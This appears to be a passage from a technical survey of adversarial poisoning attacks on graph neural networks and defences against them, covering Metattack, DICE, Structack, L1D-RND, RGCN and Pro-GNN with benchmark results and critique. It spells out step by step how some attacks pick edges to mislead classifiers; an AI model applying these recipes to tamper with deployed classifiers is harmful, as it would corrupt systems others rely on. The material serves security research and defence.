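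Most of MetaDist's strength comes from its loss function. When Peng and Xu replaced it with the ordinary divergence, the GCN's accuracy on Cora after the attack rose from 67.2% to 75.0%, about the same as under Metattack. When they removed the teacher updates instead, accuracy rose only to 68.4%.

### What the chosen edges have in common

Although these attacks search in different ways, they tend to make similar edits. Zügner and Günnemann sorted Metattack's changes to Cora ML by type.

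| Share of Metattack's changes | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Added edges | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Deleted edges | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five changes were additions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. Most deletions removed edges between nodes of the same class. Both kinds of change weaken homophily, which the GCN relies on.

Optimised attacks also tend to connect nodes with dissimilar features. Wu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. After a gradient attack on Cora, the targeted papers had many more neighbours with low similarity to them. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours. It deleted an edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.11, which is fairly high for this data, and added edges to two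 papers that shared no words with the target.

Wu and colleagues then deleted every edge with a similarity of zero before training the model. Under Nettack, this raised the share of attacked nodes that a GCN classified correctly from 2.5% to 60% on Cora and from 2.5% to 77.5% on Citeseer. The filter worked about equally well against three other attacks, which suggests that all four tend to add the same kind of edge. But none of these attacks was adaptive.

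Joining nodes of different classes only partly explains the damage, because some edges between classes are evidently much more harmful than others. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with DICE, a simple attack that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. With the same budget on Cora ML, DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and Metattack lowered it by 7.9, even though only DICE had the true label of every node, including those in the test set.

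Zügner and Günnemann looked for further differences in the nodes that Metattack connected, but found only a slight preference for nodes with few edges and for pairs that were far apart in the graph. The first preference fits the GCN's weighting, which gives neighbours with few edges more influence. They left open what else makes an edge harmful, but pointed out that an attacker who knew could do without the computationally intensive gradients.

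## How do simple attacks work without a model?

A simple attack uses a rule in place of the information an optimised attack gets from its surrogate model, mainly which nodes belong to different classes and which neighbours carry the most weight. The table shows what the attacker must know for each attack, with Nettack for comparison.

| Attack | Aim | Edges | Features | Labels | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
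| Random edits | Targeted or global | Yes | No | No | No |
| DICE | Global | Yes | No | All nodes | No |
| Structack | Global | Yes | No | No | No |
| L1D-RND | Targeted | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nettack | Targeted | Yes | Yes | Training nodes | Yes |

### Random edits and DICE

The simplest attack adds edges between random pairs of nodes. Even this attack weakens homophily when a graph has many classes. With seven classes of equal size, six out of seven random pairs join different classes, but with two classes only half do.

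DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, so every edit has the effect that random edits have only on average. The name is short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", and the method comes from a 2018 paper by Waniek and colleagues on hiding people and communities in social networks. The attacker must know the class of every node, which is a demanding requirement because most of these classes are what the model is supposed to predict. The attacker could use predicted classes instead, but would then need a model to predict them.

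Knowing the nodes' classes gave attacks only a small advantage on Cora and a larger one on PubMed. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) let each attack change 5% of the edges and then trained a GCN on the result. On Cora, random additions lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 80.6%, and DICE lowered it to 80.1%. The gap is probably small because most random pairs of nodes in Cora already belong to different classes. On PubMed, which has only three classes, random additions lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 85.9%, and DICE lowered it to 83.3%. The comparison is imperfect because DICE also deletes edges, while the random attack only added them.

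### Structack: linking distant nodes with few edges

Hussain and colleagues proposed Structack, a global poisoning attack that needs only the graph's edges. It relies on two ideas about which new edges do the most harm.

The first idea concerns degree. Hussain and colleagues took a GCN with $K$ layers, dropped the non-linear functions, and asked how much the final representation of a node $u$ changes when the original features of its neighbour $w$ change. The answer is

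$$J_{u,w} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u\, d_w}} \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{d_{v_i}}$$

where $d$ is a node's degree and the sum runs over all paths of $K$ steps from $u$ to $w$, each passing through the nodes $v_1, \dots, v_{K-1}$. Both $d_u$ and $d_w$ are in the denominator, so the neighbour's features have the most influence when both nodes have few edges.

The second idea is to use distance in place of labels. Many networks contain communities, groups of nodes with many links to each other. Nodes in the same community tend to share a class and to be only a few steps apart. A new edge between two distant nodes is therefore likely to join different communities, and often different classes.

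Hussain and colleagues tested each idea separately on five graphs. They sorted the nodes into ten groups by degree and added random edges between one pair of groups at a time. The retrained GCN lost the most accuracy when both groups contained low-degree nodes. In a similar test with ten levels of distance, edges between distant nodes reduced accuracy more than edges between close ones.

Structack combines the two ideas. For a budget of $k$ edges, it works as follows.

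1. Rank all nodes by centrality, a measure of how important a node's position in the network is. Degree is the simplest such measure. PageRank, which also counts how well connected a node's neighbours are, is another.
2. Take the $2k$ nodes with the lowest centrality and split them into the lower half and the upper half.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair made up of one node from each half. Similarity here means closeness in the graph, for instance the density of links between the two nodes' communities, or a Katz score, which counts the paths between them and gives short paths more weight.
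4. Match the nodes of the two halves one to one so that the total similarity is as low as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such matching problems, finds the best solution.
5. Add an edge between the nodes of each matched pair.

The attack only adds edges, and each chosen node gains exactly one. Hussain and colleagues tried 24 combinations of centrality and similarity measures, including random choices for either step. The seven best combinations did about equal damage, and each did significantly more than random additions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a GCN retrained after each attack changed 5% of the edges. The Structack row uses PageRank with Katz similarity, one of the seven.

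| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora ML | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random additions | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Structack | 71.7 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | Did not finish |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

Structack matched Metattack on PolBlogs and Cora ML but had almost no effect on Citeseer, so Hussain and colleagues' description of it as comparable to the best optimised attacks is fair only for the first two datasets. The tie on Cora ML may be partly due to a weak run of Metattack, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points in their test but by 7.9 in Zügner and Günnemann's, with 5% of edges changed in both. The tie on PolBlogs is more convincing because Metattack did about as well there as in the original test.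 PolBlogs has no real node features, so Metattack lacks one of its usual advantages on that dataset.

Of the attack's two steps, choosing low-degree nodes matters more on Cora and linking dissimilar communities matters more on PolBlogs. On Cora, choosing low-degree nodes but linking them at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 points more than purely random additions did. Choosing random nodes but linking dissimilar communities lowered it by 0.2 points more than random additions. On PolBlogs, the corresponding figures were 1.1 and 3.6 points. A likely reason is that PolBlogs has only two classes, which largely coincide with its communities. A random edge there has an even chance of joining two blogs of the same class, so a rule that avoids such edges helps the attack more.

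Structack is much faster than Metattack and PGD. With degree and community similarity, it took about 3 seconds on Cora, while Metattack took almost 8 minutes and PGD took 12. On PubMed, Structack took under 2 minutes and PGD took about 26 hours, though PGD had to run without a graphics processor because it needed too much memory. Metattack had not finished on PubMed after three weeks.

The attack is also easy to notice. In Cora, a budget of 5% is 253 edges, so about a fifth of all nodes gain an edge, all from the low end of the ranking. Hussain and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the degrees before and after each attack, and did the same for clustering, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. On Cora, the tests flagged the degree-based versions of Structack once they had changed more than 0.75% of the edges. The limit was 1% for Metattack, 2.5%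 for random additions and 7.5% for PGD. Structack's limit was 1% or lower on every graph, so these tests would have detected all the Structack attacks in the table above.

These experiments tested Structack only on an undefended GCN, so they do not show how well it works against a defence. The Jaccard filter of Wu and colleagues, which deletes edges between papers that have no words in common, would probably weaken it, because Structack ignores features and papers that are far apart in a citation network often share few words.

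### L1D-RND: a coin toss and two rules

L1D-RND is the simple attack in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who designed it as a baseline that any serious attack should beat. This targeted attack changes only the target's own edges. Its name stands for the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values in a list of numbers), degree and randomness. The attacker sets a budget and a sampling ratio $r$, and the algorithm repeats these steps until it has used up the budget.

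1. List the target's current neighbours.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.5, add an edge, and otherwise remove one.
3. To add an edge, draw a random sample containing a share $r$ of all the nodes that are not neighbours of the target. Link the target to the node with the highest degree in the sample, and record it as a planted neighbour.
4. To remove an edge, draw a random sample of the target's neighbours, leaving out the planted ones. Compute an influence score for each, and cut the edge to the neighbour with the highest score.

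The sampling in step 3 keeps the attack from linking every target to the same hub. If $r$ were 1%, the sample in Cora would contain about 27 papers, and the best connected of them would typically be in the top 4% of the graph.

The influence score of a neighbour $u$ is the L1 norm of the features of $u$ and all of its own neighbours taken together:

$$s(u) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}_u} \sum_j |X_{wj}|$$

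L1D-RND therefore uses the features, although it changes only edges. When the features are zeros and ones that record words, the score is a count of words over $u$ and its neighbours. A neighbour with many neighbours of its own usually has the highest count, so the removal rule also tends to pick well-connected nodes.

Suppose a target paper has 10 words and two neighbours, A and B. Paper A has 25 words and no other links. Paper B has 8 words and is also linked to two other papers, which have 12 and 15 words. The budget is two edges.

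- The first random number is 0.3, so the algorithm removes an edge. If the sample includes both neighbours, A scores 25 + 10 = 35 and B scores 8 + 10 + 12 + 15 = 45. The algorithm cuts the edge to B, although A has three times as many words.
- The second random number is 0.8, so the algorithm adds an edge. The sample contains papers with 1, 4 and 98 links, and the algorithm links the target to the one with 98.

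The algorithm does not use any paper's class, so the hub may well belong to the same class as the target. The new edge could then strengthen the correct prediction.

### How much better than random edits?

Ngo and colleagues compared L1D-RND with purely random edits on three homophilous graphs, using seven victim models and budgets of one to five edges, both with and without retraining. L1D-RND did better in 84% of these settings and caused a misclassification rate 5.15 percentage points higher on average. The gain varies greatly between victim models when the published figures are averaged separately for each one.

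| Victim model | Type | Average gain over random edits (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | Undefended | 1.9 |
| GraphSAGE | Undefended | 2.6 |
| GIN | Undefended | 3.2 |
| PNA | Undefended | 7.4 |
| GARNET | Defended | 8.4 |
| GRAND | Defended | 13.4 |
| GNNGuard | Defended | −0.8 |

Much of the overall average comes from GRAND, a defence that trains the model on randomly altered versions of the data. Against GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, L1D-RND did worse than random edits in 23 of 30 settings. The two rules add little against a GCN. With a budget of one edge on Cora and no retraining, L1D-RND and random edits each made the model misclassify 13.2% of targets.

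The coin toss may be part of the problem because L1D-RND uses half of its budget, on average, on deletions, which were far less effective than additions in Chen and colleagues' exhaustive test.

To find out which rule matters more, Ngo and colleagues also tested a version that only adds edges and one that only removes them, on Cora with PNA and GRAND as victim models. On PNA without retraining, each version misled the model on about 46% of targets, averaged over the five budgets, compared with 44% for the full attack and 35% for random edits. On these figures, removing edges works just as well as attaching hubs, which Ngo and colleagues suggest is enough by itself to do serious damage. The GRAND results cannot settle the question because they are identical for the two versions at every budget, including the standard deviations. This is hardly possible for such different attacks and probably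 reflects an error.

Ngo and colleagues also tested L1D-RND on ogbn-arxiv, where the features are continuous numbers instead of word counts. Against GraphSAGE, it did better than PR-BCD in 8 of 10 settings, though PR-BCD may have been at a disadvantage because it computed its changes on a GCN surrogate. SGA did far better than both. With one edge, it misled GraphSAGE on at least 40% of targets, compared with 17% for L1D-RND.

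### What the attacks cost

The main practical advantage of L1D-RND is its speed. The table shows how many seconds each attack in the benchmark took to change one edge for each of 50 targets.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 0.17 | 1.81 |
| FGA | 0.36 | 13.68 |
| GOttack | 8.10 | 153.77 |
| SGA | 16.90 | 18.09 |
| Nettack | 19.72 | 423.84 |
| PGD | 110.86 | 4,114.65 |
| PR-BCD | 159.17 | 173.83 |

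The times seem to leave out the training of the surrogate, because Ngo and colleagues list 0.73 seconds for FGA's surrogate alone on Cora. L1D-RND has no surrogate, so its true lead is slightly larger. (One passage in the benchmark gives times of 16.90 to 19.23 seconds for L1D-RND on Cora, but these are SGA's.)

On a small graph the difference in running time hardly matters, since FGA also takes less than a second. It matters on ogbn-arxiv, where FGA and PGD ran out of memory and Nettack took about 21 minutes per target, compared with 0.13 seconds for L1D-RND. SGA took about half a second per target after training its surrogate, so an optimised attack can also be fast if it restricts its search.

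### Should the attacker link to a hub?

Structack links nodes that have few edges, while L1D-RND links its target to a node that has many. They cannot both be the best choice for the same model and the same aim.

Structack's choice seems better suited to attacking a GCN, whose weights shrink as a neighbour's degree grows. If the target's set has three members after the attack, an added neighbour with no other links has weight $1/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or about 0.41, while a hub whose set has 100 members has a weight of only about 0.06. In the worked example, L1D-RND replaced paper B, which had a weight of 0.29, with a hub of weight 0.06, and left paper A in place with a weight of 0.41. This suggests that L1D-RND should be weak against an undefended GCN, because it adds neighbours with little weight and tends to remove those that already had the least.

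The benchmark partly supports this prediction. Against a GCN on the three homophilous graphs, L1D-RND came last of the seven attacks at every budget. With one edge on Cora and no retraining, it misled the GCN on 13% of targets, while the other six attacks misled it on 26% to 32%. But any attack that ignores classes would probably do badly here. Random edits are a better comparison because they attach nodes of ordinary degree, which have larger weights than hubs. If these weights alone determined the damage, random additions should do more damage than hubs, but L1D-RND was slightly more effective than random edits against the GCN.

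The second layer of the GCN is a likely explanation. The formula of Hussain and colleagues measures the influence of the neighbour's own features, but a hub also passes on the features of every node it is linked to, which is why Ngo and colleagues choose hubs. Suppose that each of the hub's other 98 neighbours has a set of four. In a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function, the hub's own features reach the target with a total weight of 0.02 and those of its neighbours add 0.28. The sum of 0.30 is close to the 0.34 for the planted node with no other links. However, the planted node passes on the features of one paper, while the hub passes on a blend of about a hundred. If the blend contains many classes, it may not push the target towards any particular wrong one.

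Structack also selects low-degree nodes because it is a global attack, in which a new edge can cause errors at both ends. Nodes with few genuine neighbours are easier to attack, so linking two of them can produce two errors with one edge. This reason does not apply to L1D-RND, a targeted attack, because the target is fixed and the attacker chooses only the other end of the edge. The experiments by Hussain and colleagues show that low-degree pairs work best for a global attack, but they don't show that a low-degree neighbour is best for a given target.

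The answer also depends on how the victim model weights a node's neighbours. Ma, Ding and Mei, in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), analysed a version of the GCN that takes a plain average. Every neighbour of node $i$ then has weight $1/d_i$ regardless of its own degree, so a hub counts as much as a neighbour with few edges.

Ma and colleagues used this version to choose, without a model, which nodes to attack, though their attack alters features instead of edges. For a GCN with $L$ layers, they consider a random walk of $L$ steps along the edges from each node. A node's importance is the sum of the probabilities that these walks end there. This score, which resembles PageRank, tends to favour well-connected nodes. Ma and colleagues exclude the most connected nodes, but only because a real attacker is unlikely to control them (a celebrity's account,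 for example).

Attacking the nodes with the highest scores raised the model's loss considerably but caused few additional errors, because several of the chosen nodes affected the same victims. Ma and colleagues therefore changed their method so that, after choosing a node, it skips others close to it and stops counting victims that are probably already misclassified. This raised the misclassification rate significantly, still without access to the model's parameters or predictions.

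Hussain and colleagues also point out that a model with a different normalisation might call for a different strategy from theirs. The victim models in the 2026 benchmark do differ in normalisation. PNA combines several ways of aggregating neighbours, while tuning could select a sum, a mean or a maximum for the GCN. A hub may have more effect on a model that does not scale down its contribution, which would fit L1D-RND's larger gain over random edits on PNA. This is a guess, because the benchmark did not vary normalisation separately.

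## How does RGCN try to absorb an attack?

Robust GCN (RGCN) keeps the GCN's degree-based weights and adds a second weight based on the model's uncertainty about each neighbour. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) present it in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* as the first attempt to make GCNs robust to such attacks. Ngo and colleagues call the same model RobustGCN. The relational graph convolutional network, which software libraries such as PyKEEN also shorten to R-GCN, is a different model, made for graphs with several types of edge.

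In a GCN, each node's representation is a fixed list of numbers, and a bad edge shifts those numbers. RGCN instead represents each node as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance. Zhu and colleagues argue that an unusual edit, such as a link between different communities, will give the node a higher variance, and that the model can then limit the damage by giving high-variance nodes less influence on their neighbours. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, states the assumption behind this defence as "adversarial nodes may have high prediction uncertainty".

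### What a layer computes

Each node $i$ has a list of means $\mu_i$ and an equally long list of variances $\sigma_i^2$. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the non-linear function in the GCN formula.) The first layer computes both from the node's own features $x_i$, using separate learned weights:

$$\mu_i = \mathrm{ELU}(x_i W_\mu), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i W_\sigma)$$

RGCN applies ReLU to the variances, replacing negative numbers with zero because a variance cannot be negative. Means can be negative, so it applies ELU to them, a similar function that keeps some negative values. This stage does not use the graph's edges.

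The next layer turns each variance into an attention weight,

$$\alpha_j = \exp(-\gamma\,\sigma_j^2)$$

where the hyperparameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the model penalises uncertainty. It then adds up the means and the variances of the node and its neighbours separately:

$$\mu_i' = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\mu_j \odot \alpha_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, W_\mu'\Big), \qquad \sigma_i'^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\sigma_j^2 \odot \alpha_j \odot \alpha_j}{d_i d_j}\, W_\sigma'\Big)$$

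The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a neighbour can have a high weight in one entry and a low weight in another. The sum for the means is the same as in a GCN, except for the extra weight $\alpha_j$. The sum for the variances uses the square of every weight, because multiplying a random quantity by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$. Adding the variances in this way is correct only if the neighbours' distributions are independent, which Zhu and colleagues assume to keep the calculation tractable.

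With $\gamma = 1$, a neighbour with a variance of 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.90, and one with a variance of 2 gets about 0.14. In the earlier averaging example, a planted neighbour of value −2 outweighed the target's 0.2 and a genuine neighbour's 1. Suppose the target and the genuine neighbour each have a variance of 0.1.

- If the planted neighbour has a variance of 2, the result is (0.90 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 1 − 0.14 × 2)/3, or about 0.27. The prediction doesn't change, and the defence has worked.
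- If the planted neighbour also has a variance of 0.1, the result is about −0.24, and the attack succeeds as it would against a GCN.

The weights do not have to add up to one. If all the neighbours are equally uncertain, the sum shrinks but their relative influence stays the same. The defence therefore helps only if planted neighbours have a higher variance than genuine ones.

The squared weights also mean that a neighbour with a higher variance can pass on less variance. With $\gamma = 1$, a neighbour with a variance of 0.1 contributes 0.1 × 0.90², or about 0.08, while one with a variance of 2 contributes only about 0.04. The contribution peaks at a variance of 0.5. A very uncertain neighbour therefore has little influence on the next layer, but it also adds little to that layer's variance.

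### From a distribution to a prediction

At the last layer, the model draws a random sample from each node's distribution and converts it into class probabilities:

$$z_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon \odot \sqrt{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

All the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, so the model can still train by ordinary gradient descent. Because the scores are sampled, greater uncertainty leads to more errors during training. Suppose the mean scores for two classes are 1.2 and 0.8. If both have a variance of 0.04, the sample ranks them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If both have a variance of 1, this rises to about 39%. On labelled nodes, training can reduce such errors by moving the means apart or by lowering the variances.

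If the variances all fell to zero, every attention weight would be 1 and RGCN would behave like a GCN. A penalty on the first layer works against this. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each node's distribution and a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single entry it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

With a mean of zero, the penalty is 0.70 for a variance of 0.1 and 0.15 for a variance of 2, so it discourages very small variances more than moderately large ones. In practice, the penalty sets the scale of the representations, although Zhu and colleagues say it ensures that they are Gaussian. The full training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus two penalties, this one and a standard penalty on large weights in the first layer, both multiplied by 0.0005.

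### The code differs from the published equations

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Zhu and colleagues' code and the version in *DeepRobust* agree with each other but differ slightly from the published description. The main difference is that, in the published equations, a two-layer RGCN adds up neighbours' values only once, because the first layer processes each node alone. In the code, both layers transform each node's values, apply the attention weights and then add up the neighbours' values.

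This matters for an influencer attack, which changes edges elsewhere in the graph. In the equations, a prediction uses only the target and its direct neighbours, so a new edge between a neighbour and a third node can affect the target only by changing the neighbour's edge count or the weights the model learns. In the code, the third node's features also reach the target, as they do in an ordinary two-layer GCN.

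The KL penalty is the same in both versions, because the code computes it before adding up the neighbours. GraphWar, another library, follows the code's order of steps but uses ReLU for the means and adds bias terms. Two papers that test "RGCN" may therefore be testing slightly different models.

### The original experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared RGCN with a GCN and with a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They used Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with 20 labelled nodes per class, and averaged the results of ten runs. RGCN had 16 means and 16 variances per node in its hidden layer, to match the GCN's 32 hidden units, and used the same settings on all three graphs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the clean graphs.

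| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.9 | 79.0 |
| GAT | 83.0 | 72.5 | 79.0 |
| RGCN | 82.8 | 71.2 | 79.1 |

RGCN therefore loses no accuracy on clean data. On Cora, it is already 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the GCN without an attack, so a lead of that size under attack would not by itself show robustness.

They then ran four attacks, all of which changed only edges.

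| Attack | When | Edits | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | Before training | 10% to 100% of the original edge count | Whole test set |
| RL-S2V | After training | Up to 10 per target | Targets |
| Nettack, direct | Before training | Up to 5 per target | Targets |
| Nettack, influencer | Before training | Up to 10 per target | Targets |

RL-S2V is a targeted attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to change. The three targeted attacks were aimed at test nodes with more than ten neighbours (all of them in Cora and Citeseer, and a random tenth in PubMed). Such nodes are unusual in these sparse graphs and harder to mislead than most.

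RGCN was more accurate than the other two models under all four attacks on all three graphs. Zhu and colleagues plotted these results as curves without exact figures, so the size of the lead is hard to state precisely. Direct Nettack quickly reduced the accuracy of all three models, and its curves stop at five edits because accuracy fell too low after that. GAT had the best clean accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, but its accuracy fell rapidly when random edges were added, so learned attention does not in itself protect a model.

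None of these attacks was built against RGCN. Random additions use no model, and Nettack plans its edits on a linear GCN. RL-S2V attacked a GCN, and Zhu and colleagues then tested the other models on the edited graphs. They describe RGCN's robustness as "general to any adversarial attack strategy", but attacks transferred from other models cannot establish this. An attacker who knows RGCN can compute gradients through all its steps, and Mujkanovic and colleagues needed only this for their adaptive attack.

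Later comparisons by other researchers were less favourable to RGCN, even without adaptive attacks. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that RGCN improved only marginally on a GCN and a GAT. Under one of its attacks, RGCN and the GCN both did poorly compared with the GAT, the reverse of Zhu and colleagues' ranking, although the GAT's results varied a lot between runs. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) poisoned citation networks by removing up to 2,000 edges or adding up to 5,000. Its own model, which treats the edges as uncertain, did better than RGCN, especially when edges were added. Both papers, like Zhu and colleagues' paper, were promoting their own method.

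### Do attacked nodes have a higher variance?

Zhu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for their explanation of why RGCN works. In one test, they varied $\gamma$ on Cora while adding random edges. The model was more accurate with attention weights than without them ($\gamma = 0$), and the gap grew as they added more edges. Setting $\gamma$ too high reduced accuracy, probably because it also blocked information from genuine neighbours. The attention weights evidently help against random edges, but the test does not show that they work by detecting tampering. Weights that only suppress unreliable features would also help, and would help more in a noisier graph.

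More direct evidence comes from a plot of the average first-layer variance of Nettack's targets, which rose significantly with the number of edits. Jin and colleagues cite this as proof that attacked nodes have higher variances than normal nodes, but the plot only compares attacked nodes with the same nodes after fewer edits. It includes no untouched nodes, whose variance may also have risen.

The rise is also puzzling, because in the published equations the first-layer variance depends only on a node's features and the learned weights, and the attack changed neither directly. Nettack ran before training, so the model may have learned different weights from the altered graph. Another possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues measured the variance after the extra round of adding up neighbours in their code.

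In that case, part of the rise could be a side effect of degree. The code's first layer divides each node's variance term by that node's number of edges, then averages the results over the target and its neighbours. A new neighbour with few edges therefore tends to raise the average, whatever its class. Suppose all nodes have the same variance term, and a target has 11 neighbours whose sets (each neighbour plus its own neighbours) have six members. Adding five neighbours whose sets have three members raises the target's variance by 31%. Adding five hubs whose sets have 50 members lowers it by 27%. Nettack should favour neighbours with few edges, because they have more weight in a GCN, so the variance could rise without reflecting anything suspicious. Likewise, an attack that links its target to hubs, as L1D-RND does, could make the target look more certain. This is an inference from the formula,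 and Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

The plot's scale runs from an average variance of 0.14 to 0.26. With $\gamma = 1$, the corresponding weights are 0.87 and 0.77, so even a rise across the whole scale would reduce a typical node's influence by only about a tenth. Some entries may have much higher variances than the average, but the average weight cannot be below 0.77, because the exponential function is convex.

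A higher variance at the target may not help the target. A node's attention weight scales the information it sends, including what it sends to itself. If the target's variance rises, its own features count for less in its own prediction, while a planted neighbour with a low variance keeps its full weight. In the averaging example, raising the target's variance from 0.1 to 2 moves the result from −0.24 to −0.29, further into the wrong class. A high variance at the target can protect other nodes from it, which is useful against a global attack but not against a direct attack on the target.

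### The variance does not measure disagreement

RGCN's formula for the variance does not detect whether a neighbour fits in, which the model would need to do to catch a planted edge. The first layer computes each node's variance from that node's own features, and the next layer adds up the neighbours' variances without using their means. Three neighbours with means of 1, 1 and 1 produce the same variance as three with means of 1, 1 and −2, if their own variances and degrees are equal.

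A formula that did measure disagreement is easy to write down. If the model treated a neighbourhood as a mixture of distributions with equal weights, the variance of the mixture would be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (\mu_j - \bar{\mu})^2$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. RGCN has a version of the first term but nothing like the second. For values of 0.2, 1 and 1 the second term is 0.14, and for 0.2, 1 and −2 it is 1.61, so a planted neighbour would stand out clearly.

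*Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) argues that any model of uncertainty on homophilous graphs should make a prediction less certain when the neighbours' own predictions conflict. The paper compares its model with 13 others, including RGCN, and reports that uncertainty rose in all models when edges were moved at random or DICE was used. But it measured uncertainty from the final class probabilities, which become less decisive in an ordinary GCN too, since averaging neighbours from different classes pulls the scores together. The result therefore doesn't show that RGCN's internal variance responds to conflict between neighbours.

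### Could training make up for this?

RGCN learns the weights that produce the variance, so training might in principle make the variance depend on tampering, even though the formula itself does not. The analysis below is an inference from the equations and the training procedure, not an experimental result.

A model cannot learn anything about an attack that comes after training. Under the published equations, a two-layer RGCN's attention weights depend only on features and learned weights, so editing an edge cannot change them. RGCN still did better than the GCN against RL-S2V, which edits the graph after training. That advantage must have come from something other than learning about the attack or adjusting attention to it, unless it came from the code's extra round of adding up neighbours.

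That extra round lets the second layer's attention weights depend on neighbours, but they still cannot detect conflict. The second layer multiplies the combined variances by learned weights and applies ReLU, which is a convex function, so if the neighbours have equal degrees, an even mix of two kinds of neighbour can never produce a higher variance than the average of what each kind would produce alone. A model with more layers could learn more complicated responses, but Zhu and colleagues used two.

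When the attack comes before training, the model learns from the altered graph. It might learn to give a high variance to papers containing certain words if those papers often push their neighbours towards the wrong class. A targeted attack provides only a weak signal for this, however. The target is a test node, so its label is not part of the training loss, and a handful of planted edges may hardly affect the few papers in Cora that have labels. The KL penalty covers every node but does not depend on the edges. A global attack that changes hundreds of edges would affect more labelled nodes and so provide a stronger training signal.

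Even then, RGCN can only learn to lower the weight of a whole node, not of a single edge. A planted neighbour is usually an ordinary paper whose features are good evidence about papers in its own field and misleading only for the target. Its attention weight is the same for every node it is linked to, so lowering that weight to protect the target also takes useful information away from its genuine neighbours. The Jaccard filter of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the two ends of each edge. *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (2020) keeps RGCN's idea of giving uncertain nodes less influence, but it measures uncertainty about the model and about the data separately, and bases the weight of each edge on the uncertainty of both its nodes.

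RGCN's gains over a GCN may instead come from training with random noise. Since the model has to classify labelled nodes correctly despite the noise, it may learn to keep the classes further apart, so that an attacker needs more edits to change a prediction. Comparing the variances of planted neighbours with those of genuine neighbours of the same degree could separate the two explanations, but Zhu and colleagues measured only the targets' variances.

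## How does Pro-GNN try to repair an attacked graph?

RGCN leaves an attacked graph as it is and can only reduce the influence of a whole node. Pro-GNN, short for Property GNN, edits the graph itself. It learns a weight for every possible edge while it trains a GCN, so it can weaken one planted edge and leave a node's other edges alone. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, designed it for poisoning attacks that change only edges. (Wei Jin also led the 2020 survey of attacks and defences mentioned earlier.)

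### How an attack changes the graph

To clean a graph, a defender needs some idea of what clean graphs look like. Jin and colleagues rely on three properties that many real networks share: most pairs of nodes have no edge, linked nodes tend to have similar features, and the adjacency matrix has low rank.

The rank of a graph's adjacency matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, which is roughly the number of different connection patterns in the graph. For example, a graph might have two groups of three nodes, with each node connected to itself and to the others in its group. Its matrix has only two different rows, so its rank is 2. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups, the two nodes it connects each get a unique connection pattern, and the rank rises to 4.

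Singular values show the change in more detail because they measure the strength of each of the separate patterns that add up to the matrix, while the rank only counts how many singular values are not zero. In the example, the nonzero singular values go from 3 and 3 to 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. The two large values still describe the two groups, and the two small ones come from the planted edge.

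Jin and colleagues found the same effect with Metattack, which enlarged the singular values and quickly raised the rank. Deleting the planted edges lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones. The planted edges also tended to join nodes with very different features, as Wu and colleagues had found for other attacks. An earlier defence, GCN-SVD, makes the attacked graph low-rank by keeping only its largest singular values, then trains a GCN on the result.

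### The objective

Pro-GNN looks for a cleaned graph $C$ and GCN weights $\theta$ that together minimise five terms:

$$\min_{C,\,\theta}\; \|A' - C\|_F^2 + \alpha\|C\|_1 + \beta\|C\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta, C)$$

Here $A'$ is the graph that the defender receives. $C$ must be symmetric, and its entries can take any value between 0 and 1.

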